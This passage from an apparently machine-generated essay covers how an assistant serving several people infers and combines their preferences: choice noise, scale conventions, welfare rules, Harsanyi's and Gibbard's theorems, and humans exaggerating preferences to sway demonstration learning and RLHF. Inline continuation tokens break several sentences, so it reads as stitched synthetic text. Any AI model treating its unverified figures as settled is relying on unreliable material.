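| Ana with β = 15 | 0.2 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Total with the first Ana | 0.6 | **0.8** | 0.6 |
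| Total with the second Ana | 0.2 | 0.53 | **0.6** |

For both versions of Ana, β multiplied by the values gives 3, 2 and 0. Both therefore say "do A", "do B" and "do C" with the same probabilities, 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04, and the assistant could not tell them apart however many more instructions it received. The second Ana cares a third as much about dinner but is three times as reliable at choosing. The assistant should pick B for the first Ana and C for the second.

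The system doesn't need to know β precisely. Given how Ana and Ben behave, B has the highest total as long as neither person's β is more than twice the other's. Beyond that, the option preferred by the person with the lower β has the highest total, because if two people waver equally, the one who is worse at choosing must have stronger preferences.

If the assistant assumed that everyone has the same β, it could compare the options without knowing what β is, since changing everyone's β by the same factor rescales all the totals equally. But it would then mistake unreliable choices for weak preferences. Suppose Ana's values are 0.6, 0.4 and 0, but she is tired and her β has fallen to 2, while Ben's is still 5. If the assistant assumes β = 5 for both, it will estimate her values at 0.24, 0.16 and 0. Because Ana is tired, it will choose C, which is worth 0 to her, with an estimated total of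 0.6 against 0.56 for B.

The assistant could also measure β on a choice whose stakes it already knows, as in the second experiment by Shah and colleagues. If one option is 0.2 better for Ana and she picks it 73 per cent of the time, her β is about 5. If she picks it 95 per cent of the time, her β is about 15. This method assumes that she is equally reliable in both settings, and Shah and colleagues warn that people may have different biases in different tasks. It also assumes that 0.2 points for Ana are worth as much as 0.2 points for Ben, which the assistant was trying to find out.

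The assistant can still tell that both people would prefer B to a coin toss between A and C, because whatever their β, B lies two thirds of the way from each person's worst option to their best. But the assistant can't tell from this whether to prefer B to C.

### Putting everyone on one scale

A designer can also set the scale by assumption. Fickinger and colleagues assume that each person's values add up to 1. Another convention gives everyone 0 for their worst option and 1 for their best. Both conventions lead to B in the running example, but they can lead to different choices in other cases. Suppose Ana's values are still 0.6, 0.4 and 0, while Ben's are 0.1, 0 and 0.9. The totals are then as follows.

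| Convention | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each person's values add up to 1 | 0.7 | 0.4 | **0.9** |
| Each person's values run from 0 to 1 | **1.11** | 0.67 | 1 |

Ben cares almost entirely about one option. The first convention therefore separates his best and worst options by 0.9 points, but Ana's by only 0.6. The second gives both people equal ranges, and A then wins because Ben slightly prefers it to B.

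The first convention also penalises people who like many things. Suppose the original values apply, but restaurant A has two other branches, which Ana likes just as much as the first and Ben values at 0. Ana's values must still add up to 1, so each of the three branches now gets 0.27 and B gets 0.18. B's total falls to 0.58 and C's stays at 0.6, so the assistant switches to C, even though Ana's feelings about the original three restaurants haven't changed.

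Using a range from 0 to 1 avoids that problem but treats mild and intense preferences alike. If Ben has an allergy that makes eating at A dangerous, and Ana merely prefers A's music, the difference between the best and worst outcomes is one point for each of them.

Making values add up to 1 may not settle the scale. If the assistant doesn't know β, Ana's behaviour also fits values of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25 with β = 20, which also add up to 1 but make C the best option for the pair. The designer has to assume a value for β or decide that everyone's worst option is worth 0.

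These conventions are statistical assumptions because they select one scale from many that fit the data equally well. They are also ethical choices because they determine how much one person's gain counts against another's loss. The assistant would still have to compare Ana's values with Ben's if it maximised the smallest value instead of the sum.

In the 1930s, the economist Lionel Robbins argued that no observation could test whether one person's satisfaction was greater than another's, and that anyone who compared them was making a value judgement. John Harsanyi, also an economist, replied in the 1950s that people make these comparisons constantly by imagining themselves in each other's position, and that their similar psychology gives them some basis for doing so. The scale calculation supports Robbins for choices like Ana's. Harsanyi's reply resembles Armstrong and Mindermann's point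 that people understand one another through shared assumptions. An assistant could adopt those assumptions too, but its designers should acknowledge that the assumptions did not come from the data.

### Why reliable people can be harder to serve

A perfectly rational person is the ideal principal for an assistant that has only one. When the assistant has several principals, perfectly rational choices can hide how strongly each person holds their preferences, which the assistant needs to know.

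This is the reason for the contrast in the repeated game of Fickinger and colleagues. As β grows without limit, the robot's regret (its total loss compared with always using the best option) is zero with one person, but with several people and some sets of values it grows at least in proportion to the number of rounds. The paper states these two results without proofs, but the restaurants show why the second is true. Consider two possibilities:

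- Ana and Ben have their usual values. B is then best, and choosing A or C loses 0.2 points per round.
- Ana cares only about A and Ben only about C, with each favourite worth 1. A and C are then best, and choosing B loses a full point per round.

People who choose perfectly behave the same way in both cases, so the robot cannot learn which one it is in. If it chooses B in a fraction q of the rounds, it loses 0.2 × (1 − q) per round in the first case and q in the second. The best compromise is q = 1/6, which loses about 0.17 points per round either way. After 1,000 rounds the robot has lost about 167 points, and no cleverer way of learning from these choices could guarantee a smaller loss. (Fickinger and colleagues average people's values instead of adding them, which would halve these figures.)

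Mistakes can solve this problem. With β = 5, the usual Ana names B 26 per cent of the time, while an Ana who cares only about A names it less than 1 per cent of the time. Over ten instructions, the usual Ana has a 95 per cent chance of naming B at least once, and the other Ana has about a 6 per cent chance. As Ana becomes more reliable, the robot has to wait longer for her to name B.

| Ana's β | Average number of instructions until she names B |
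|---|---|
| 5 | 4 |
| 20 | 56 |
| 50 | 22,000 |

The same effect can appear with a single person when the system needs to know more than which option the person likes best. *Human irrationality* reports that some kinds of irrationality improved reward inference when the system knew which kind it was dealing with. But choices can also be too unreliable to be useful. Xing shows that when attention is low, the number of comparisons needed to tell which of two options is better grows in proportion to 1/(β²δ²), where δ is the difference in value. Halving β therefore quadruples the number needed.

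The robot must also determine why someone wavers. Xing distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the options are close from those that are hard because the difference is hidden. Ana may switch between A and B because she likes them almost equally, or because she hasn't read the menus and would strongly prefer A if she had. Her choices alone may look the same in both cases. Extra evidence can help. Xing shows, with data from a perceptual task, that response times and eye movements carry information that choices do not.

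## Turning several inferred objectives into one decision

Suppose an assistant has overcome these difficulties and knows exactly what each restaurant is worth to Ana and to Ben, on a common scale. It still needs a social welfare function, a rule that turns those values into one number to maximise. The assistant can't learn that rule by observing what Ana and Ben like. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) likewise separates the statistical task of learning preferences from the normative choice of how to combine them.

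The table applies three rules to the usual values, and then to a case in which B is worth only 0.25 to each person.

| Rule | B worth 0.4 to each | B worth 0.25 to each |
|---|---|---|
| Largest sum | B (0.8, against 0.6 for A or C) | A or C (0.6, against 0.5 for B) |
| Largest minimum | B (0.4, against 0) | B (0.25, against 0) |
| Ana's wishes come first | A | A |

In the right-hand column, the sum and the minimum give different results, even though the assistant knows every value. More evidence about restaurants would make it more certain of the values, but the results would still differ.

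### Whether evidence can reveal the rule

*Learning Social Welfare Functions* (Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues, 2024) shows how to infer the rule a policy-maker uses to balance people's interests from past decisions, provided that the system knows what each decision was worth to each person. For example, a policy-maker who prefers 1 point for each of two people to 3 points for one and nothing for the other isn't maximising the sum. If the system knows how much weight the policy-maker gives each person, the number of comparisons it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of people. Otherwise, it grows slightly faster than the number of people. The researchers suggest applying the method to health officials' decisions during the Covid-19 pandemic, such as closing schools.

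But the inferred rule is the policy-maker's own. If a manager has booked team dinners for years, an assistant could learn from her bookings how she balances her staff's wishes. Those bookings would not show whether Ana and Ben's dinner should follow the same rule.

Ana and Ben may also have views about what is fair. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* distinguishes preferences about one's own welfare from preferences that take everything into account, including other people and morality. If Ana and Ben both think the assistant should maximise the sum, it can act on that agreement. If Ana favours the sum and Ben the minimum, the assistant again has to reconcile conflicting preferences, this time about rules instead of restaurants.

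The distinction also matters when the assistant adds up people's values. If Ana's value for B already includes her pleasure at Ben's enjoyment, adding Ben's value counts his enjoyment twice.

### The sum and Harsanyi's theorem

The best-known argument for adding people's values is a theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states it with three premises:

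- The group's ranking of options, including gambles, obeys expected utility theory, so a gamble is worth the probability-weighted average of its possible results.
- Each person's ranking does too.
- If one gamble is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good for the group. If it is also better for someone, it is better for the group. (This is the ex ante Pareto principle. "Ex ante" means before anyone knows how the gamble turns out.)

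It follows that the group's value must be a weighted sum of the individual values. By the third premise, the group's value for an option can depend only on what the option is worth to Ana and to Ben. By the other two, a coin toss between two options lies halfway between them for Ana, for Ben and for the group. Only a weighted sum, plus a constant that doesn't affect choices, behaves this way for every pair of options and every probability. (Harsanyi's own proof contained a mistake, according to *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026), but later authors supplied correct ones.)

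The minimum is an example of how other rules go wrong. Suppose a fourth restaurant, D, is worth 0.2 to each person. A coin toss between A and C gives each of them 0.3 on average, so both prefer the toss to D. If the assistant finds the minimum for each result and then averages, the toss scores 0 and D wins, against both people's preferences. If it averages for each person first and then takes the minimum, the toss scores 0.3 and wins, even though it can only lead to A or C, both of which the assistant ranks below D. *Assessing risky social situations* (Fleurbaey, 2009) describes this as a choice between the Pareto principle and rationality that anyone who wants to favour equality has to make.

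The theorem doesn't determine the weights, because any positive weights satisfy its premises, including weights that favour Ana or Ben enough to make A or C win. Harsanyi argued separately for equal weights by imagining an observer with an equal chance of being each person, who would choose the option with the highest average value. For Ana and Ben that is B, at 0.4 against 0.3. The philosopher John Rawls later argued that someone who doesn't know which person they will be would instead choose the option with the highest minimum value.

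The main objection to the sum is that it ignores how value is distributed. Fleurbaey reports that many analysts consider this a fatal flaw. In an example from the economist Peter Diamond, a prize either goes straight to Ann or is decided by a coin toss between Ann and Bob. The total is the same, so the sum rule ranks the two options equally, although only the toss gives Bob a chance. Fleurbaey replies that if having had a chance matters, the values being summed should already include it.

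Another objection, from Amartya Sen and John Weymark, is that the theorem adds up utilities derived from people's choices between gambles, which may not measure well-being. Greaves answers that "well-being" had no precise scale before decision theory offered one, so the dispute is largely about the meaning of a word. The gap between utilities and well-being is wider for an assistant, because a reward inferred from how often Ana wavers need not match one inferred from the gambles she would accept.

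The theorem also takes the probabilities as given. Mongin and Pivato (2018) warn that it does not extend well to the framework most economists now use, in which people form their own probabilities.

### The minimum and the rules in between

Maximising the minimum protects whoever would do worst. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012), in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, describe two children who will go blind unless a stranger, Teresa, treats them. One medicine leaves both with partial sight, worth 0.8 to each. Another gives one child full sight, worth 1, and leaves the other with a severe impairment, worth 0.65. The second medicine has the higher total, 1.65 against 1.6, but Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve think Teresa should choose the first if she knows which child the second would leave severely impaired.

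The problem with maximizing the minimum is that even a tiny loss to the worst-off person outweighs any gain to someone else. That rule would select a restaurant worth 0.40 to both Ana and Ben over one worth 0.39 to Ben and 1 to Ana. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve don't give the worst-off person such absolute priority.

A family of rules called power means connects the sum and the minimum. For two people with values x and y, the power mean is

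((x^p + y^p) / 2)^(1/p)

At p = 1 it is the average, which gives the same choices as the sum. As p approaches 0 it becomes the square root of x times y, which ranks options by the product of people's values, a rule known as Nash welfare. As p falls towards minus infinity it approaches the smaller of x and y. In the example where B is worth 0.25 to each person, the assistant chooses B for every p below about 0.79 and A or C above it. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2025) points out that even a small change in p can produce a very different policy.

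The sum and the minimum also require different facts about people. *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (2024) sets out which rules can satisfy standard conditions, such as treating everyone alike, when only some comparisons between people make sense. The sum requires comparable gains, because the assistant must know whether a step from C to B matters as much to Ana as a step from A to B does to Ben. The minimum requires comparable levels, because the assistant must know which of them is worse off at B. If no comparison between people is possible, no rule satisfies the conditions. This result is Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem.

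For example, adding 0.5 to all of Ana's values changes none of her choices. The totals become 1.1, 1.3 and 1.1, so B still has the highest total. But the minimums become 0, 0.4 and 0.5, so C now has the highest minimum. An assistant that uses the minimum therefore has to know where zero lies on each person's scale, and it can't learn that from their choices between restaurants.

### Authority and agreement

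Ranking people by authority avoids these comparisons. If Ana ranks above Ben, the assistant chooses A and considers Ben's wishes only to break ties. It needs to infer little more than Ana's favourite, so the theory for a single person applies again. But Ben's losses don't count when Ana has a preference. Choosing A over B gives Ana 0.2 more and Ben 0.4 less, and the assistant would still choose A if Ben lost a hundred times as much. The ranking also needs its own justification, and Ana and Ben have equal standing.

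*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes that people negotiate norms for each kind of AI system, instead of having the system maximise their combined preferences. These norms can differ from what a simple count of preferences would favour. For instance, most users might enjoy a chatbot that writes out copyrighted stories, but an agreed norm could let copyright holders veto this. A norm for judging harm could give priority to the people the harm would affect most.

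A norm can be much easier to apply than a welfare function. Ana and Ben could agree to take turns, and an assistant could follow that norm using only their two instructions. Each would average 0.3 per dinner, less than the 0.4 they would get from B, but the assistant wouldn't have to estimate how much either likes B. The paper therefore distinguishes the procedure a system follows from the standard people use to judge it. Someone who believes in maximising the sum could still choose turn-taking for an assistant that estimates values badly.

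Bargaining depends on what happens if the parties fail to agree. If the alternative is a coin toss, both prefer B. If Ana has already booked a table at A, she gets 0.6 without an agreement and has no reason to accept B. The paper proposes that an agreement should improve on a fair starting point, or rest on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject. Someone still has to judge what is fair or reasonable, but people may agree on that more easily than on a complete ranking of outcomes.

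The paper suggests that when people don't reach an agreement, a system could follow the norms they would have agreed to. If one person's choice hardly affects the other, each can have a separate assistant. Ana and Ben could eat separately, but they would give up their shared dinner.

### Averaging over what the assistant doesn't know

So far the assistant has known everyone's values. In practice it has a posterior, and the order of the calculation matters. Fickinger and colleagues prove that an assistant does best in expectation if it applies the welfare function to each possible set of rewards and then averages the results. With W for the welfare function, it should choose the option a that maximises

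E[W(r₁(a), …, rₙ(a))]

and not W(E[r₁(a)], …, E[rₙ(a)]), which is the welfare of the average rewards. Their proof covers planning over several steps as well. Once W has turned each possible set of rewards into one combined reward, the assistant can plan with the average of those, as it would for one person whose objective it didn't know.

Suppose option X is worth either 0 or 1 to each of two people, independently and with equal probability, while option Y is certain to be worth 0.4 to both.

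| Value of X to Ana and to Ben | Probability | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.25 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 and 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 1 | 0.25 |

Y has a minimum of 0.4, so an assistant that maximises the expected minimum chooses Y. If it averaged each person's value for X before taking the minimum, it would get 0.5 and choose X, although in three cases out of four X is worth nothing to at least one person.

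The order of adding and averaging makes no difference to the sum, because the average of a sum always equals the sum of the averages. The expected total is 1 for X and 0.8 for Y either way. The assistant needs only each person's average reward and can ignore how Ana's rewards vary with Ben's.

The expected minimum depends on how Ana's and Ben's tastes are related. If they always feel the same way about X, its expected minimum rises to 0.5 and X is chosen. If exactly one of them likes it, the expected minimum is 0. X beats Y when the probability that both like it is above 0.4. The separate model assumes that people's tastes are unrelated, which can change the decision under the minimum even if every individual average is correct.

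The choice of rule also changes the decision in the running example. After hearing "do A" and "do C", the assistant in the first section used the sum and picked A or C. If it used the expected minimum instead, with the same posteriors and treating the two people as independent, it would choose B, which scores about 0.07 compared with 0.01 for A or C.

Some people defend taking the welfare of averages because it respects what each person would want in advance. Teresa's case tests this view. Suppose she can't tell which child would do badly with the unequal medicine. Each child's expected welfare is then 0.825 with that medicine, higher than the 0.8 with the equal one. But Teresa knows that with full information she would choose the equal medicine, whichever child it was, so Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve argue that she should choose it now.

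An American task force faced a real decision of this kind in 2009. It judged that routine mammograms for women in their forties had slightly lower expected value for each woman than no routine screening. It recommended against routine screening, although screening would have helped the women who would otherwise be worst off.

The case for averaging welfare is stronger when the uncertainty is about people's objectives. The children don't know how the medicine will affect them, but Ana already knows whether she likes X. The average of 0.5 reflects only the assistant's uncertainty, so choosing Y doesn't override a risk she wants to take.

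Repetition doesn't remove this kind of uncertainty either. Kim and colleagues note that the welfare of averages suits a policy that runs many times and accumulates rewards. If Ana's and Ben's enjoyment of X varied independently from night to night, the worse-off person would average about 47 points per dinner over 100 dinners, compared with 40 from Y. But if Ana simply dislikes X, she will dislike it every time. With fixed tastes, the worse-off person's expected average over 100 dinners is only 25.

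The assistant must also decide whether to apply the rule to each dinner or to the whole series. Suppose Ana and Ben have two dinners, and going to A and then C gives each person 0.6 in total, while going to D twice gives each 0.4. If the assistant applies the minimum to these totals, it chooses A and C. If it takes the minimum at each dinner and adds the results, A and C score 0 and two visits to D score 0.4, so it chooses D. *It's a matter of timescale* (2026) treats these as separate objectives. The theorem combines rewards moment by moment, whereas the second paper by Fickinger and colleagues applies the welfare function to a whole course of action.

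When an assistant averages welfare across possible outcomes, two welfare functions that rank all certain outcomes the same way can still disagree about uncertain ones. Suppose the assistant favours equality by adding up the square roots of people's values. Option X is equally likely to be worth 1 to both people or 0 to both, and option Y is certain to be worth 0.4 to each. X scores 1 on average and Y scores about 1.26, so the assistant chooses Y, even though X can't create inequality and is worth more to each person on average.

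Fleurbaey's solution is to score each outcome by the value that, if everyone had it, would be just as good as that outcome. X then scores either 1 or 0, and its average of 0.5 is higher than Y's score. The minimum and the power means already score outcomes this way. The drawback is that the assistant can seldom evaluate one group of people without considering everyone else, including people its decision won't affect.

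### Uncertainty about the rule itself

An assistant that doesn't know which rule to use could assign probabilities to the rules, as it does to objectives. Suppose it gives the sum and the minimum a probability of one half each, in the case where B is worth 0.25 to each person. A scores 0.6 under the sum and 0 under the minimum, for an average of 0.30. B scores 0.5 and 0.25, for an average of 0.375, so the assistant would choose B.

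But the scale of each rule is arbitrary, so comparing rules raises the same problem as comparing how strongly people feel. Multiplying every total by ten doesn't change which option has the highest total, yet A would then average 3 and B only 2.625.

The assistant also can't improve the probabilities by observing Ana, the way it improves its beliefs about her. If she names B next time, the assistant learns that she probably likes B, but not whether to maximise the sum or the minimum. If she says what she thinks is fair, it learns only about her views. Someone who believes there is a correct rule could treat the probabilities as degrees of moral belief, but they would have to revise them through moral argument.

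Averaging over rules produces another rule. With two people, for example, giving equal weight to the average and the minimum is the same as adding a quarter of the higher value to three quarters of the lower one. The designer has to defend that formula just as they would have to defend the sum. A prior over rules can express a compromise clearly, but choosing the prior then amounts to choosing the rule.

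Kim and colleagues avoid a prior by computing a small portfolio of policies. For every power mean from the minimum to the average, at least one policy in the portfolio achieves a chosen fraction of the best possible score. The algorithm starts near the minimum, finds the best policy there and checks how far the power mean's exponent, p, can rise before that policy might fall short. It then finds a new policy and repeats the check. The portfolio's maximum size depends on the chosen fraction and on the ratio between the largest and smallest rewards, but not on the number of people. In a healthcare example, three policies were enough to guarantee 60 per cent of the best score for every power mean in this range.

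When B is worth 0.25 to each of Ana and Ben, it is the best choice under the minimum, where A and C score 0, and it reaches 83 per cent of the best score under the sum. An assistant could therefore choose B as a reasonable hedge without deciding between the rules.

With larger portfolios, people have to make the final choice after seeing how each policy affects different groups. The designer still decides which rules to consider, and rules based on power means don't account for vetoes or authority. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that in high-stakes settings the rule may need justification from the people it affects or from an institution, and that researchers shouldn't select it only because it predicts preferences well.

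## Why people have reason to exaggerate

Every welfare rule takes people's values as input, and an assistant has to get those values from the people themselves. Once Ana knows the assistant will add her numbers to Ben's, she can work out which numbers would get her the best dinner, and those may not be the true ones.

### When the payoffs differ

In their second paper, Fickinger and colleagues study a two-stage version of the multi-principal assistance game, with one robot serving N people. Each person first gives a demonstration τᵢ, which is a sequence of situations and actions. The robot watches all the demonstrations and then acts, trying to maximise

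W(r₁(τ), …, r_N(τ))

where τ is the robot's own sequence of actions and W is a social welfare function, in their case the sum. Person i chooses the demonstration that maximises

E[rᵢ(g(τᵢ, τ₋ᵢ))]

where τ₋ᵢ stands for everyone else's demonstrations and g is the robot's procedure for turning demonstrations into behaviour.

With one person, both expressions measure the same reward, so the person and the robot share a goal. With several people, the robot serves the group while each person pursues their own reward, so the game is no longer fully cooperative. The person in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* chooses actions partly to inform the robot. Ana can also influence the assistant's beliefs through her actions, but she sometimes gains by making those beliefs wrong.

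### What Ana gains

Suppose the assistant asks Ana and Ben to give each restaurant a value, requires each person's values to add up to 1, and picks the restaurant with the highest total. It tosses a coin to break ties. Ana and Ben can each answer honestly or claim to care only about their favourite.

| | Ben is honest | Ben claims 0, 0, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ana is honest | B: 0.4 each | C: 0 for Ana, 0.6 for Ben |
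| Ana claims 1, 0, 0 | A: 0.6 for Ana, 0 for Ben | A or C by coin toss: 0.3 each on average |

If only Ana exaggerates, the reported totals are 1 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.6 for C, so she gets her favourite. Exaggerating is better for her whatever Ben does, because it gives her 0.6 instead of 0.4 if he is honest and 0.3 instead of 0 if he isn't. The same is true for Ben. If both exaggerate, each expects 0.3, although each would have got 0.4 if both had been honest. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

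If Ben is honest, Ana can get A with a modest lie, by reporting any value above 0.7 for A and assigning the rest to B.

How much people can gain by exaggerating depends on the scale. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen (2013), in *Truthful Approximations to Range Voting*, study the same rule with everyone's scores running from 0 to 1. Ana's honest scores would then be 1, 0.67 and 0. She couldn't raise her score for A, and scoring B at 0 would only produce a coin toss between A and C, which she likes less than B. But the rule still doesn't always reward honesty. If Ana's true score for B were 0.3 and Ben's were 0.8, B would win when both were honest, and Ana would gain by claiming 0 to force the coin toss.

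With three people, the best lie depends on what the others say. In this example, each person's numbers again add up to 1. Cara honestly reports 0.6 for B and 0.4 for C, while Ben claims to care only about C. If Ana is honest, C wins with 1.4 against 1.0 for B. If she claims to care only about A, C still wins. Her best report is that she cares only about B, because B then wins with 1.6. The assistant would then be wrong even about which restaurant is her favourite.

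### Gibbard's theorem

The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved that no rule can remove this problem without giving up a great deal. His theorems concern game forms, procedures that turn what people choose to say or do into an outcome. A strategy is dominant if it is at least as good for a person as any other, whatever everyone else does. A game form is straightforward if everyone has a dominant strategy, whatever their values.

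Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, showed that when chance plays no role, a game form is straightforward only if one person dictates the result or there are at most two possible results. Gibbard (1978), in *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes*, extended the analysis to procedures that use chance.

Fickinger and colleagues apply the 1978 theorem to learning from demonstrations, treating each possible demonstration as a strategy. The theorem covers versatile demonstrations, meaning those that are dominant for a whole region of reward functions and not just for a few finely balanced ones. On these, any straightforward procedure must be a random mixture of two kinds:

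- A unilateral procedure listens to one person, who chooses from a fixed menu. The menu can include lotteries.
- A duple procedure fixes two outcomes in advance and never produces any other.

The simplest unilateral mixture draws a name from a hat and does what that person wants. For Ana and Ben, this gives a total of 0.6, compared with 0.8 for restaurant B. A duple procedure could draw two restaurants at random and hold a vote between them, which gives nobody a reason to lie. Ana and Ben would disagree about every pair, so if a coin toss settled each tie, each restaurant would be chosen a third of the time and the average total would be 0.67.

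A unilateral menu can sometimes do better. For example, the assistant could pick Ana or Ben at random and offer that person either B or a coin toss between A and C. With her actual preferences, Ana takes B, which is worth 0.4 to her, over the toss, which is worth 0.3. If she cared only about A, she would take the toss. The same applies to Ben, so the assistant gets the best total in both cases, and neither of them gains by pretending. But whoever wrote the menu had to know that B was the likely compromise. If their favourites were B and C, and both ranked A second at 0.4, this menu would give an average total of 0.65, while choosing A would give 0.8.

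Even these menus are ruled out if the procedure uses only rankings and must never choose an option that everyone likes less than some other option. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, proved that only random dictatorship then remains.

A person's dominant strategy can be to exaggerate. When only Ana and Ben report numbers that add up to 1, each one's dominant strategy is to claim everything for their favourite. The procedure is therefore straightforward. If both follow their dominant strategies, it becomes a coin toss between A and C, which is a mixture of two dictatorships, as the theorem requires.

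### Three ways out and their limits

Gibbard's theorems assume that people may have any preferences. Conitzer and Walsh, in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, describe the best-known exception, single-peaked preferences. If the restaurants are ordered from cheapest to most expensive and everyone likes an option less the further it is from their ideal price, the assistant can ask for favourites and choose the median one. If Ana's favourite is A, Cara's is B and Ben's is C, it would choose B, and nobody could get a result they liked better by lying. But a designer can't make preferences fit this pattern. Someone might like both A and C because they serve Thai food and dislike B because it doesn't, and rejecting that ranking as invalid would force them to submit a false one. Fickinger and colleagues argue that rewards for real tasks often have several peaks.

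Payments can also make honesty worthwhile. Suppose Ana had to pay an amount equal to what Ben loses when the assistant considers her wishes. Without her, Ben would get C, worth 0.6 to him. If she reports her values honestly, the assistant picks B, and she pays 0.2 and is left with 0.2. If she claims to care only about A, she pays 0.6 and is left with nothing. This works if Ana and Ben value money equally and the assistant can charge them. Most assistants can't charge people, and when people's wealth differs, what they would pay is a poor measure of how much they care.

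The third hope, that working out the best lie is too hard, holds for some voting rules in the worst case. Under single transferable vote, which eliminates the weakest candidate round by round, finding a successful manipulation is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast on every case. But Conitzer and Walsh report that one algorithm often found manipulations quickly even with hundreds of candidates. With three restaurants, Ana has only six rankings to try.

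### Misleading a robot by demonstration

Computational difficulty does not stop people from giving misleading demonstrations either, at least when the robot uses feature matching, a widely used family of methods. As in MIRD, rewards are weighted sums of feature counts, such as steps spent on grass. The robot pools everyone's demonstrations and finds the weights that make the demonstrations most likely, assuming Boltzmann noise. At the best fit, the counts the robot expects from its own behaviour equal the average counts in the demonstrations.

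That average is easy to manipulate. Suppose Ana wants the robot to spend 6 steps on grass and Ben's demonstration has 2. If Ana honestly shows 6, the robot learns to spend 4. If she shows 10, the average is 6 and she gets exactly what she wants. With N people, her target for each feature is

N × (the count she wants) − (the sum of the other people's counts)

Sometimes no demonstration can reach the target, which may even be negative, so the person demonstrating looks for the one that comes closest. Fickinger and colleagues turn this search into a least-squares problem. They describe a demonstration by how often it takes each action in each situation at each step, and the rules of movement become linear constraints on those frequencies. A computer can solve this problem in polynomial time, so the work grows at a manageable rate as the problem gets larger.

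The result assumes that Ana knows what the others will demonstrate. It also uses the match between feature counts as a stand-in for her reward. The first paper describes its solution only as an approximate best response.

In that first paper, Fickinger and colleagues tried the method on a simulated 5 × 6 grid with three features and 40 steps per demonstration. The strategic demonstrator gave the features weights of 0.9, 1 and 0. An honest demonstration was best when the other demonstrator cared only about the first feature, which both of them liked, but a misleading one was better when the other cared only about the third. The best choice therefore depended on the other person's preferences, which would not happen under a straightforward procedure.

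### Strategic labellers

Language-model training has the same weakness when the people who compare responses care about the resulting model. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that people can manipulate two existing methods for learning from labellers who disagree. In one example, the first labeller cares only about one feature of an answer, say detail, and the second only about another, say humour. Answer A scores 0.5 on both, while answer B scores 0.75 on detail and 0 on humour. If both labellers are honest, A wins with a total reward of 1 against B's 0.75. If the first labeller pretends to dislike humour as much as they like detail, A's total falls to 0.5 while B's stays at 0.75. B then wins, and the first labeller's true reward rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

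A method that maximises the smallest value can fail in the same way. Suppose the second labeller gives half weight to each feature. If both labellers report honestly, the minimum is 0.5 for option a and 0.375 for option b, so the method picks a. If the first labeller pretends to dislike humour, option a appears worthless to them, and the method picks b instead.

One strategic labeller can do far more damage than this. Suppose nobody cares about a third feature, such as whether the answer rhymes. Answer a is worth almost 1 in total to the honest labellers and nothing to the strategist. Answer b rhymes, and is worth 0.01 to the strategist and nothing to anyone else. By claiming to love rhyme, the strategist makes b win and gains 0.01, while the others together lose almost 1. This works only because each honest labeller's preferences are weak, so that together they carry no more weight than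 the strongest preference one person may report.

The paper also argues that any strategyproof method with k labellers can guarantee at most 1/k of the best total welfare. The proof turns an election into a training problem with one question, in which each candidate is a possible answer. Each labeller's favourite is worth 1 to them, their second choice just under 1, and everything else almost nothing. If the training method is strategyproof, the voting rule it produces must be too. Without randomness, that leaves two possibilities:

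- One labeller dictates. Suppose the dictator narrowly prefers answer 1 to answer 2, while everyone else puts answer 2 first and answer 1 last. The method picks answer 1, with a total of about 1, although answer 2 has a total of about k.
- Only two answers can ever win. If everyone agrees that both are nearly worthless, the method loses almost all the available welfare.

The proof has a gap for methods that use chance. Its example has many possible answers, and each labeller has a different favourite but the same second choice. The proof then assumes that random dictatorships and duples are the only strategyproof rules, but Gibbard's theorem allows any unilateral rule. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen mention one that picks at random between one voter's top two options. In the proof's example, this rule would choose the shared second choice half the time and so get about half of the best welfare.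 It may be possible to repair the bound by giving each labeller several near-perfect favourites of their own, all ranked above the shared option, which would defeat this rule.

Even then, the bound would hold only with a large number of options. For three options and many voters, each with values running from 0 to 1, Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen found a randomized strategyproof rule that guarantees more than 66 per cent of the best welfare. They also proved that no such rule can guarantee 94 per cent.

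Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, are more optimistic because they study a different kind of decision. They treat a model's use as a long series of choices between two responses, and assume that each person's preferences are linear in a fixed set of features. Under these assumptions, a vote on each pair is strategyproof. They prove that ordinary training on pooled comparisons is also strategyproof if labellers make no mistakes and the training questions resemble the ones the model will face. Random dictatorship can still lose almost all the available welfare, for instance when a few people care intensely about something and most mildly prefer the opposite. But it lost only a limited share in their four datasets, which covered kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot responses and moral dilemmas.

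The result about pooled training doesn't cover an assistant that picks one winner from three options, or labellers whose choices are inconsistent. With β = 5, B has the highest Borda count in Ana's and Ben's pooled comparisons, at 0.575. If Ana chooses A every time it appears, instead of sometimes choosing B over it, A's count rises to 0.54 and B's falls to 0.51, so A wins. None of her answers about A is false, since A is her favourite, but she has hidden how close B comes to it.

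### What this does to the posterior

If an assistant's observation model assumes that people are sincere, the assistant will mistake exaggeration for strong preference. Suppose the assistant thinks Ana is equally likely to have her usual values or to care only about A, and she claims values of 1, 0, 0. The assistant's conclusion should depend on how many people with her usual values would make the same claim.

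| Share who would exaggerate | Probability that Ana has her usual values | Estimated value of B to her |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Half | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| All | 0.50 | 0.20 |

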